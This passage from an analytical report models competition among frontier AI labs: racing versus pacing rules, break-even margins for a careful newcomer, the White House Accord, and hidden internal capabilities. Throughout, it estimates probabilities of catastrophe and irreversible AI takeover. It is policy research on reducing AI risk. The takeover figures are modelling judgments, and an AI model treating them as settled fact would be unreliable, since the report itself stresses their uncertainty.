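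A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt. The labs still finish in under six years because their computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in that time. By this report's calculation, the common rule more than triples each lab's payoff, even though the labs wait almost four times as long. Customers might object to waiting more than four extra years for better AI. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7%, and the probability of catastrophe is 47%.

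### The prize and the ignored hazard

There is no single answer to how much of the extra risk from racing comes from the contest for the prize and how much from the hazard that each lab ignores.

If the contest for the prize is removed first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. That is 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. If each lab first has to count all of its own hazard, the probability falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

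The order in which the two forces are removed matters because they multiply. A lab's private gain from arriving a month earlier is 2.75%, of which 0.25 points come from discounting and 2.5 from the prize. A lab that counted all its hazard would stop speeding up when *V* reached 2.75%. Counting only a third of the hazard triples that threshold to 8.25%, so removing either force first also removes part of the other's effect. The split between them also depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. When racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

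The calibration largely determines how strong the contest is. Gan assumed that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on research, then chose κ to match. Discounting and ignored hazard alone could explain a research share of only 0.33%, so the contest had to account for the rest. If labs race for another reason, such as prestige or a belief that they are the safest, a policy that made the market less winner-takes-all would slow them less than the model implies.

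Publishing all capability findings immediately would remove both forces. It would end the contest, and any lab's research would advance every lab, so each would bear the full hazard of its contribution in proportion to its gain. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule.

### How the number of labs matters

Adding a lab raises the racing hurdle because each lab counts a smaller share of the hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from. The hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Two labs spend 11% of their computing power on research and finish in 27.7 months, with a 53% probability of catastrophe. Four or five labs spend all they can on research, which is 95% after the fixed 5% for safety, and finish in 14.6 months, with an 81% probability of catastrophe.

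These figures don't measure the effect of a new lab joining, because Gan rescales the hazard so that an industry moving at a given speed is equally dangerous however many labs it has. With two labs instead of three, each accounts for half of the industry's hazard rather than a third, so each is 50% more dangerous and has a stronger reason to slow down.

Gan also considers a variant in which a lab's hazard at a given speed stays the same when others join. Each lab then contributes *H*(*x*)/3 whatever the number of labs, and the racing hurdle becomes

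3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)Π/(Π + *NB*).

Gan gives no table of results for this variant, so the fixed-hazard figures below are this report's own calculations from the model's equations and baseline inputs.

| Labs | Research share, rescaled hazard | Catastrophe, rescaled hazard | Research share, fixed hazard | Catastrophe, fixed hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 34% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
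| 4 | 95% | 81% | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 34% | 87% |

With fixed hazard, the labs go fastest when there are three. With more than three, each lab has a smaller chance of the prize and less to gain from a head start, so it slows down. The total risk still rises because a catastrophe can start in more places.

### When one lab slows down

If one of the three labs adopts the pace of the common rule on its own, the other two slow only to 35% research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The common rule would lower it to 6%, so the careful lab achieves 27% of that reduction, and almost all the remaining hazard comes from its rivals.

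This restraint leaves the careful lab worse off, and its rivals get most of the benefit. By this report's calculation, the lab's chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1% and its payoff falls by a fifth, while each rival's payoff more than doubles. If the lab keeps 5% of its computing power for research, its chance of winning is about 14%, but the probability of catastrophe is then 65%.

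When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up. They become more likely to win the prize, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe but can also increase what they gain from a further head start. Gan shows that a small amount of restraint slows rivals if Π/*B* is above *N*(*N* − 2) and speeds them up if it is below, where Π is the prize and *N* is the number of labs. With three labs, the threshold is 3, which is also the baseline value of Π/*B*, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. With four labs, the prize would have to be more than eight times *B* for rivals to slow down. The corner-cutting response could therefore be positive or negative, even if everyone believes the lab's promise.

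### When a careful lab joins

The fall from 75% to 57% applies to a careful lab that is already in the race or replaces one of the others. A newcomer's effect should be measured against the two-lab race it joins. With rescaled hazard, that race has a 53% probability of catastrophe, so even a third lab that does almost no research seems to raise the probability by 4 percentage points. With fixed hazard, the increase is about 1 point.

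The table gives the fixed-hazard results for different kinds of newcomer, all with the same computing power as the two incumbents. The rows for staying out, extra safety research and perfect safety are this report's own calculations.

| What the third lab does | Incumbents' research share | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 34% | 56% |
| Spends 0.06% on capability research | 35% | 57% |
| Spends 5% on capability research | 44% | 65% |
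| Spends 10% on capability research | 46% | 68% |
| Races at 50%, with 25% on safety research | 50% | 68% |
| Races at 50% and is perfectly safe | 50% | 60% |
| Races at 50%, like the others | 50% | 75% |

None of these newcomers lowers the risk. A perfectly safe lab that races at full speed adds no hazard of its own, but it makes the incumbents raise their research share from 34% to 50%. The incumbents then finish about two months sooner, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 4 or 5 percentage points. A newcomer can avoid this only by going so slowly that it hardly competes.

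The break-even formula was more favorable to joining because it assumed that only one system would be decisive, so a careful winner would prevent a careless rival's system from being that one. In Gan's model, the winner gets a larger share of the market, but the losers still complete their own dangerous takeoffs. Winning therefore doesn't improve safety, and *w·m*, the benefit of joining in the break-even formula, is zero. A newcomer could still reduce the risk by discouraging the others, but even a perfectly safe one would have to be about 15 months ahead of them.

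A lab that replaces another gives up less if it helps by doing extra safety research than by slowing down. If one of the three moves 20% of its computing power from customers to safety research and keeps 50% on capability research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. Cutting its capability research to 10% would have about the same effect, but the lab would lose much of its chance of the prize. Its rivals don't respond to the extra safety research, because their odds depend only on arrival dates. The lab does lose revenue from customers, which its payoff in the model doesn't include.

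### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 regulatory proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The proposal presents them as example numbers and stresses how uncertain its writers are about how fast takeoff will be and how hard it will be to make AI safe. In the example, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These measures lower the probability of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

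With three companies, the example allows each a risk of roughly 1% a month. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is enormously high by ordinary standards, and notes that American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour.

Gan uses the 40% to determine how much safety researchers learn in a month. The calculation assumes that the reduction from 75% to 40% comes from a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, while safety research continues and computing power doesn't grow. But the scheme in the example, which is not a pause, would also push companies to design safer systems, monitor them more closely and withdraw any that misbehave. If those measures produced most of the reduction, a month of delay would be worth less than the model assumes.

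Most of the other inputs are Gan's own assumptions, including how the labs divide their computing power, how the hazard is spread over the takeoff period and how large the prize is. The calibration starts from the 18 months and 75% for racing labs and produces the figures for the common rule, for other numbers of labs and for one lab's restraint.

The labs in the model can't change speed when they see a rival pull ahead, and computing power grows at the same rate however much a lab earns. The model also leaves out the spread of safety discoveries between labs, which is one of the main ways a careful lab might help. It includes danger only until the takeoff ends, so it doesn't cover what people or governments might do with the finished systems.

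The three-lab model also leaves out foreign competitors. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds a follower country that starts six months behind and at first gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A common rule that bound only American labs could hardly last 69 months in that situation. Some rules that make the leader's labs safer raise the worldwide risk, because they slow those labs late in the takeoff period, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. The 12-month figure is another judgment by the AI Futures Project, so neither model is independent confirmation of the other.

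### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text calls for four layers of oversight at each company: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

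President Trump called the accord "morally binding," but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). According to the text, laws might follow. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit speed. Each lab gains as much as before by arriving early, so the racing hurdle stays at 8.3% a month. Turning the four layers into law would not change this. Labs would not keep a voluntary promise to go slowly, since each would gain by breaking it.

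The audits could still lower the risk by leading the companies to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further, to about 46% by this report's calculation, if the labs kept their original speed. But the added safety work makes racing less risky, so they raise their research share from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would lower the probability to 4%. The model does not estimate how well the audits would work, and the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

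The AI Futures Project proposes limiting the speed of AI development by requiring each company to use, for example, at least 70% of its computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves up to 5% for improving capabilities. By this report's calculation, the takeoff period in Gan's model would then last 33 months and the probability of catastrophe would be about 12%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the AI Futures Project expects some of the safety research to make AI more capable as well. Companies that agreed on such limits among themselves would also need to avoid breaking antitrust law.

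A careful lab might join the race partly to help bring about a common rule, but it would have to be quite influential for this to justify joining. Suppose that two incumbents would race forever without the lab, and that the lab races as they do until all three agree on a rule at the start of the takeoff period. Using the fixed-hazard figures, the lab's entry raises the probability of catastrophe from 56% to 75%, while a common rule would lower it to 6%. By this report's calculation, the lab breaks even if its presence gives such a rule a 28% chance of being adopted. If foreign competition limits the delay to 12 months, a common rule lowers the probability only to 47%, and the lab needs a 70% chance to break even.

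## What a lost month costs under different takeoff assumptions

The break-even examples so far assume that a lost month raises the probability of catastrophe by *v* = 1 percentage point. Nobody has measured *v*. Different assumptions about the takeoff period give values from less than a tenth of a point to about 3 points. Under some assumptions *v* is negative, meaning that arriving sooner makes catastrophe less likely.

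### Less knowledge, less exposure

If every lab arrives a month earlier, researchers know less about safety at each level of capability, but dangerous systems are in use for less time. In Gan's three-lab calibration, the first effect is about four times as large as the second, so arriving earlier increases risk overall.

If safety does not improve with calendar time, only the second effect remains. Gan finds that a month of delay then increases the hazard at every speed, and that labs would not slow down, whether racing or following a common rule. Losing a month can also lower the risk when safety research works, but slowly. By this report's calculation, this would happen if racing still carried a 75% probability of catastrophe but safety research were less than about a quarter as productive as Gan assumes.

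Gan gives another case in which haste helps, even though researchers learn steadily. If advanced systems are no more dangerous than early ones, and the danger comes only from having systems in use, researchers have no especially dangerous stage to prepare for. A longer takeoff then only adds months of exposure.

So the sign of *v* depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this either.

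### Break-even margins

Multiplying Gan's value of a month, *V*, by the probability of avoiding catastrophe gives *v*. In the baseline, *v* is 8.3% × 25%, or about 2.1 percentage points. If a newcomer brings decisive AI forward by three months, has a 25% chance of winning and provokes no corner-cutting, its break-even margin is 3 × 2.1 / 0.25, or about 25 points.

The table repeats this calculation, which is this report's own, for Gan's other cases.

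| Takeoff period and risk at full speed | Value of a month (*V*) | Cost of a lost month (*v*) | Break-even margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months, 75% | 8.3% | 2.1 points | 25 points |
| 36 months, 75% | 10.4% | 2.6 points | 31 points |
| 9 months, 75% | 4.6% | 1.15 points | 14 points |
| 18 months, 25% | 1.7% | 1.3 points | 15 points |

Losing a month does less harm when the takeoff period is short, because the same total danger falls within fewer months and skipping one avoids more of it. With a nine-month takeoff period, the exposure effect is 6.4% a month instead of 2.6%, while the knowledge effect hardly changes. Labs in Gan's model respond by racing harder, and they put 95% of their computing power into capability research if they value a head start as much as in the baseline.

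The last row requires a larger relative difference in safety between the newcomer and its rivals than the first, even though the margin is smaller in percentage points. In the first row, the rivals' risk is 75%, so a 25-point margin means the newcomer has to be a third less dangerous than they are. In the last row, their risk is 25%, so a 15-point margin means it has to be 60% less dangerous.

These marginal values describe the effect of a very small change in speed, and the table extends them to three months. In the baseline this matters little. When Gan's labs race as fast as they can, they finish 3.4 months sooner than in the baseline and the risk rises by 6.4 points, or 1.9 points a month. But three months is a third of a nine-month takeoff period. Even labs that spend 95% of their computing power on capability research only shorten that period to seven months, so the 14-point margin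 is a rough extrapolation.

The table also keeps the break-even formula's assumption that only the winner's system matters, which does not hold in Gan's model.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) offers another set of judgments, relating the risk of an AI takeover to the effort put into preventing one. It puts the risk at 75% with almost no effort, and at 7% if countries cooperate closely and spend ten years on a slow, controlled takeoff. Two plans fall between these. In one, the US government secures one to three years for safety work, and in the other, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months.

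Dividing the 68-point difference by 120 months gives about 0.6 points a month. At that rate, the break-even margin in the three-month example is 7 points. But the first few months of extra time are probably worth much more than the last few. The ten-year plan also includes heavy investment in safety, so time alone does not account for all 68 points.

### Months lost early and late

Gan's figures apply only after takeoff has begun. Older estimates of the risk added by losing a month before takeoff are far smaller. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes a 50% chance that a superintelligent AI built that year would cause a catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers this chance by about 1 percentage point. Losing a month then raises the risk by 0.08 percentage points, and the break-even margin in the three-month example is 1 percentage point.

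The forecaster elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, put the risk at 60% if human-level AI arrived between 2025 and 2030, and at 55% if it arrived in the following decade. That is a drop of about 0.06 percentage points a month between the midpoints of the two periods. The two scenarios may differ in more than the arrival date, so the forecasts do not isolate the effect of changing it. Elifland doubted that delay would help much, partly because it might leave researchers with less time to study powerful systems.

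If these estimates are right, a newcomer's effect on risk depends heavily on which months it takes away. Suppose it makes the takeoff period start six months earlier, at 0.08 points per month, and shortens that period by one month, at 2.1 points. The total is 2.6 points, four fifths of it from the one month lost during takeoff. If the newcomer has a 25% chance of winning, it needs a safety margin of about 10 points to break even.

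Losing an early month may do more harm now than it did in 2022. Amodei argues that current models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. If research just before the takeoff period were as productive as Gan assumes it is during that period, losing a month then would mean a loss of about 3 points. This is more than the 2.1 points in the table because waiting before the takeoff period adds no exposure to dangerous systems.

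The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down late in takeoff is worth more than slowing down early, because the danger is greatest near the end, when more capable AI can also help with safety research. Gan's calibration also places most of the hazard in the last three months, but it implies nearly the opposite about when to slow down.

The next table shows how a one-month pause changes the probability of catastrophe in Gan's baseline, depending on when the pause begins. Safety research continues during the pause, and computing power does not grow. The calculations are this report's own.

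| When the pause begins | Latest system stays in use | Labs withdraw it during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | −3.0 points | −3.0 points |
| After 15 months | −0.9 points | −2.2 points |
| After 17 months | +2.9 points | −1.4 points |

An early pause works best here because Gan assumes that researchers learn at a constant rate, and what they learn early makes every later stage safer. A pause one month before the end leaves little time for the new knowledge to reduce risk, and a very dangerous system is running during the pause. If that system stays in use, the pause lowers the risk only if safety research at that point is more than three times as productive as Gan assumes. The AI Futures Project thinks it would be, and may well be right. If not, a late pause helps only if the labs also stop using the dangerous system.

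By this calculation, a newcomer that shortens the early part of the takeoff period by a month adds about 3 points of risk. If it shortens only the last few weeks, it might reduce the risk.

### Computing power that accumulates

In Gan's model, computing power quadruples in a year even during a slowdown, so a lab that starts the takeoff period a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research.

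Computing power grows during a pause. If the lab still spends half of it on capability research afterward, it gets through the takeoff period in 11 months instead of 18. By this report's calculation, a year's pause at the start then delays arrival by only five months. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 52%, but it would fall to 40% if computing power did not grow during the pause.

The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" because it could fuel a very fast takeoff if an international agreement to go slowly collapsed. In the project's *AI 2040* scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which leaves time for a great deal of unused computing power to build up. The plan addresses this partly through an arrangement that would put the countries' computing power at risk of destruction if the agreement broke down.

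The same mechanism is an argument for speeding up early. Suppose a newcomer makes the takeoff period start a year earlier without affecting how quickly chips accumulate. The labs then begin with a quarter of the computing power they would otherwise have had, and the takeoff period lasts almost 27 months instead of 18, so it ends only about three months sooner.

By this report's calculation from Gan's equations, the newcomer lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 55% if safety research before the takeoff period is useless. If that early research is as productive as research during the takeoff period, the lost year instead raises the probability to about 90%. The longer takeoff period and the lost year cancel out if early research is roughly half as productive. But a successful newcomer would probably also attract investment in chips, so the takeoff period would lengthen less.

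According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, cheap, plentiful hardware would also let more groups build superintelligent AI, including groups too small to afford a safety team. Having a few large labs buy the hardware first could prevent this but might also bring superintelligence sooner. Slowing hardware progress would avoid both problems.

### What else happens while the world waits

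A longer wait also means more exposure to dangers that safe, superintelligent AI might remove. The 2022 calculation puts the total risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics at about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the 1 percentage point that a year of AI safety research removes.

The risks from other new technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. The paper uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, which put the risk this century from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and give similar figures for other future technologies. Together they come to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If AI arrived first and were safe, it might help people handle these technologies. But spread over a century, 8 points is less than a tenth of a point a year. The risk would have to be concentrated in about eight years to match what a year of safety research is supposed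 to achieve.

The greatest harm from waiting may be deaths from disease and aging. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligent AI might prevent most deaths from these two. His argument considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes they would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately would then give them a longer life expectancy than never launching if the chance that it killed everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

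That comparison is between launching now and never launching. Someone deciding whether to wait one more month has to weigh the extra safety against the chance of dying in the meantime, which is about 0.2% with 40 years of life expectancy. So waiting is worthwhile if it raises the probability of surviving the launch by more than about 0.2% of its current value. Gan's *V* measures the same proportional change, and in the baseline it is about 40 times that threshold.

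By this report's calculation, even someone who cared only about living as long as possible should want Gan's labs to slow down. Life might be much better after the launch, which is a reason to hurry. With a discount rate of 3% a year, this could raise the hurdle to at most about 0.5% a month, still far below 8.3%.

Delay long before the takeoff period may not be worthwhile. In the 2022 estimate, a year of research raises the probability of survival from 50% to 51%, a relative increase of 2%. On Bostrom's assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile only if the relative increase is at least about 2.4%. Someone who accepted both sets of numbers would want to reach the takeoff period quickly and then slow down.

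This is close to what Bostrom recommends, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In a version of the model where safety progress varies over time, researchers learn at a moderate rate until they have a system ready to launch. They then learn very quickly for weeks or months, because they can study the real system and use it in their research, and fairly quickly for about another year. After that, progress slows. In many cases, the best policy is to hurry to build a launch-ready system, then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely.

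The wait is short because most of the gains come early. Launching soon is favored if safety progress is very fast, because the system quickly becomes safe, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. In another version, the best launch date is sooner if a system keeps passing safety tests and later if it keeps failing them.

Bostrom's pause happens before wide deployment, as in the column of the pause table where labs withdraw the dangerous system. It also requires that nobody else launches in the meantime. A newcomer that speeds up the early years might do little harm on Bostrom's assumptions, unless its presence makes the later pause harder to arrange. An estimate of *v* based only on the early months would leave out that harm.

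Bostrom leaves future generations out of the analysis. Counting them would generally strengthen the case for waiting, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later lives, while a delay of a few years would take very little away from a long future.

### How long the takeoff period might last

The AI Futures Project's model gives median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for the length of takeoff, depending on whose assumptions it uses. If the full-speed risk is 75%, a lost month then adds between 1.15 and 2.1 percentage points of risk. But the forecasts are very uncertain, with a 10% chance that takeoff will last longer than 3.6 years on the fastest set of assumptions and longer than 15.5 years on the slowest. Group members' median forecasts for the start of takeoff range from 2027 to 2030, so a lab that joins the race now may have few early months left, when losing one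 adds less risk.

AI progress has sped up by most measures, though this does not settle how long the takeoff period will last. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that three of four capability measures show an acceleration around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, shows a steady trend.

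*v* depends on whether safety research speeds up too. For shorter takeoff periods, Gan assumes that researchers still learn about as much in a month, which is why losing a month does less harm. If the AI systems that shorten the takeoff period also make safety research several times faster, researchers learn several times as much each month, and losing one could do more harm than the 2.1 points in the baseline. If those systems speed up only capability research, the labs may pass through the most dangerous stages before safety researchers have learned much.

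## What a careful leader can do with a lead

A lab that is ahead can slow down for a while without losing first place. In the 2013 model, a bigger lead let the winner keep more safety. In a race that unfolds over time, a leader that slows down also uses up its lead, so it has to consider what happens when its rival catches up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written after Amodei's call for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

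### A race above a moving threshold

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A year of racing adds one year's worth of capability. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

The hazard is zero while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard can jump at once, grow with the firm's distance from the threshold, or both. The danger continues after a pause until safety catches up, because existing systems are still above the threshold. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, only further development is dangerous, so the hazard disappears when both firms stop.

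A firm's profit at any moment is

exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability),

where *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*, and a catastrophe ends the profits of both.

In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races, while the leader runs to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either the threshold reaches it or the rival catches up. If the threshold reaches it first, the leader then moves along the threshold at speed *g*. Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it together. If they are already above it, both pause, unless they are so far above it that waiting would be worse for them than racing.

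The follower races because only the more advanced firm's capability affects the hazard, so catching up raises the follower's profit without adding danger. The leader may choose a distance of zero, or it may decide never to pause. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the leader either starts to give way at once or never does.

### Three regions

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*), and each firm's future is worth 1/[*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)] times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β*, but the hazard works like extra discounting, and the value is 1/[*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *h*]. Here *h* is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is with the actual hazard. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

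*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Below this boundary, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing.

The other boundary comes from asking whether a leader would slow down against a rival that never will. Slowing down alone costs more than slowing down together, because the rival's progress keeps eating into the leader's profit. The leader gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, so racing remains an equilibrium as long as

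*h* ≤ (1 − *g*)*α*.

Between the two boundaries, both profiles are equilibria. Above the second, only pacing is.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is one half. They don't specify the unit of time. If it is ten years, firms discount at 30% a year, and the boundaries are effective hazards of 5% and 10% a year. The example's effective hazard is 9%, between the two, so both profiles are equilibria. The actual hazard starts at zero and rises by 6.4 percentage points for each year's worth of capability above the threshold. By this report's calculation, a race that starts on the threshold carries a 33% probability of catastrophe within five years and 80% within ten, compared with zero under pacing.

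Suppose one firm is on the threshold with a one-year lead. If it races, its future is worth 3.45 years of current profit. If it moves along the threshold instead, the rival needs two years to catch up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and its future is worth 3.40 years of profit. If the rival also moves along the threshold, the leader's future is worth 3.70 by this report's calculation. So the leader's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

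A larger lead makes a firm less willing to slow down in this region, because the rival takes longer to arrive and start cooperating. In the example, a leader on the threshold paces only if its lead is below about 2.9 years. Firms can also get too far above the threshold. If two level firms are more than about 6.5 years above it, they race even in the pacing profile, since safety would need 13 years to reach them. (Both limits are this report's calculations.)

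Profit-seeking firms might also cooperate by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits. If they are patient enough, this is an equilibrium, and both earn more than they would by pacing. It is more dangerous than pacing, though, because they cross the threshold.

### Why faster safety research may not end the race

Both boundaries fall as *g* rises, because pacing then gives up less growth. A larger *α* raises both. With a constant hazard, a larger *β* lowers only the first boundary, so stronger competition for customers makes joint pacing more attractive without making racing harder to sustain. The discount rate matters only if the hazard grows with distance. In that case, more patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years of a race, which favors pacing.

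Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous. If the threshold rises at 90% of the firms' top speed, a year of racing takes them only about five weeks' worth of progress further above it. The gain from racing shrinks along with the danger, and the danger won't necessarily exceed the gain.

Suppose the hazard rises in proportion to distance. Letting *g* approach 1 in the paper's formulas then shows that racing remains an equilibrium at every safety speed below the maximum if each year's worth of capability above the threshold adds no more than *α*(*r* − *α* + *β*) to the yearly hazard. That limit is 4 percentage points with the example's profit and discount rates. Below 2 points, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium at any safety speed. The example's figure is 6.4 points, and by this report's calculation, racing there stops being an equilibrium once *g* exceeds about two thirds.

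Faster safety research still helps if the race continues. If the hazard rises by 3 points instead, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the probability of catastrophe in the first ten years of a race from 53% to 14%. But the firms keep moving further from the threshold, and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

### Hidden capabilities

In the setup so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and deploy them after a fixed lag. Until a firm deploys a model, its rival can't see it, and the model produces neither profit nor danger.

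A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret for the length of the lag. With *g* at one half, a one-year lag lets it build a half-year lead before its rival notices. The rival can respond by racing, but it never closes the gap because both firms have the same top speed. At intermediate hazards, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. The table gives the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium, using the example's profit and discount rates. The calculations are this report's own and assume a constant hazard above the threshold.

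| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | none |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | any |

Real lags have sometimes been long enough to matter near the lower boundary. *How useful is the information you get*, Buck's post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, says that OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. Buck's median guess is that an insider's private information is now about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. But a company confident that it was well ahead would be under less pressure to release its models, so secrecy could increase just when one lab has a lead to use.

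*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. A fifth expected public deployment. One participant expected labs to sell weaker versions and keep the full models for themselves.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI tried something similar for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), giving the evaluation group access to their most capable internal models and information about their pace of progress. Participation was voluntary, and a company could withdraw without anyone outside knowing. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, but a firm would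 need such comparisons to know whether its rival was keeping pace. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, as of October 2026.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should report about internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Developers could put some of this in public documents and some in the private reports that laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice call for. Private reports would not shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model unless regulators acted on them or passed the relevant facts to rivals.

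### Would a careful newcomer spend its lead?

The model always has exactly two firms, which both maximize profit and are equally careful, so applying it to a lab that is deciding whether to join the race is this report's inference. A newcomer that took the lead and then behaved like any other profit-maximizing leader would not make anyone safer by being in front.

A careful leader would presumably count more than its own lost profits. If it considers a catastrophe twice as bad as losing them, the constant hazard above which it would slow down against a rival that always races falls from 10% to 5% a year. But it can use its lead only once. In the example with a one-year lead, slowing down delays the start of the race by two years, which lowers the probability of catastrophe within ten years from 80% to 64%. The probability falls to zero only if the rival is willing to pace after catching up.

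The lead also has to make up for any acceleration. Suppose the newcomer's entry puts the frontier three months' worth of capability further above the threshold. With *g* at one half, safety needs six months to close that distance, so the newcomer would have to pause for six months and lose that much of its lead. With a smaller lead, it could not undo its own acceleration without falling behind.

Leads of this size are about what planners expect. At the same *g*, the lead of two to nine months in Greenblatt's plan would let a leader move along the threshold for 4 to 18 months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months, but it also assumes a leader inclined to press on and accept a large risk of AI takeover to improve its chances of winning. Such a leader would keep most of its lead. In the model, nothing a firm does can raise the threshold faster, but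 a real company could use the time to move staff and computing power to safety research.

In this model, a careful firm that is behind should speed up. It has no lead to use, it adds no hazard until it reaches the front, and a close rival gives the leader more reason to pace. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives similar advice based on different reasoning. It recommends that a careful developer scale up its capabilities aggressively until AI is speeding up AI software research more than threefold, and only then consider options such as a long coordinated pause. This advice is much riskier if trailing labs can cause a catastrophe, as they can in Gan's model, or if the leader speeds up because a rival is catching up.

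The model even contains an argument for joining. By this report's calculation, a firm with no rival and a constant hazard would race at any hazard below 10% a year, because it would keep all the growth in profit. With two firms, pacing becomes possible once the hazard reaches 5% a year. But the model leaves out the main ways a newcomer could do harm. In the model, a second firm cannot bring AI forward, because the lone firm is already going as fast as anyone can, and a second firm does not add another place where a catastrophe could start.

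A careful newcomer also cannot always get its rival to pace by promising to pace no matter what the rival does. At a constant hazard of 9%, the rival's future is worth 4.0 years of profit if it paces too and 4.2 if it races ahead, so it races. The promise works only when the hazard is 10% or higher. At lower hazards, the newcomer has to threaten to race if its rival does, and a careful lab can hardly make that threat credible.

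A lab that is unlikely to lead could work on the threshold instead. *Ten people on the inside* suggests that when the leader is irresponsible, responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader can adopt. Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress as given, but if such research increased that speed, both firms would have more reason to pace.

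## Race games played by people and by language models

The models so far assume that labs work out their best choice from the payoffs. Researchers have also had people, and more recently language models, play a simple AI race to see what they choose. These experiments adapt a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) designed in *To regulate or not*.

In each round, a team chooses between safe and unsafe development. Safe development costs extra and moves the team one step forward, while unsafe development moves it *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. Teams earn a little in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that always chooses unsafe development has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings. For a team that chooses it half the time, the probability is *p*/2. The setback affects only the team that took the risk, so it is not a catastrophe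 in the sense used elsewhere in this report.

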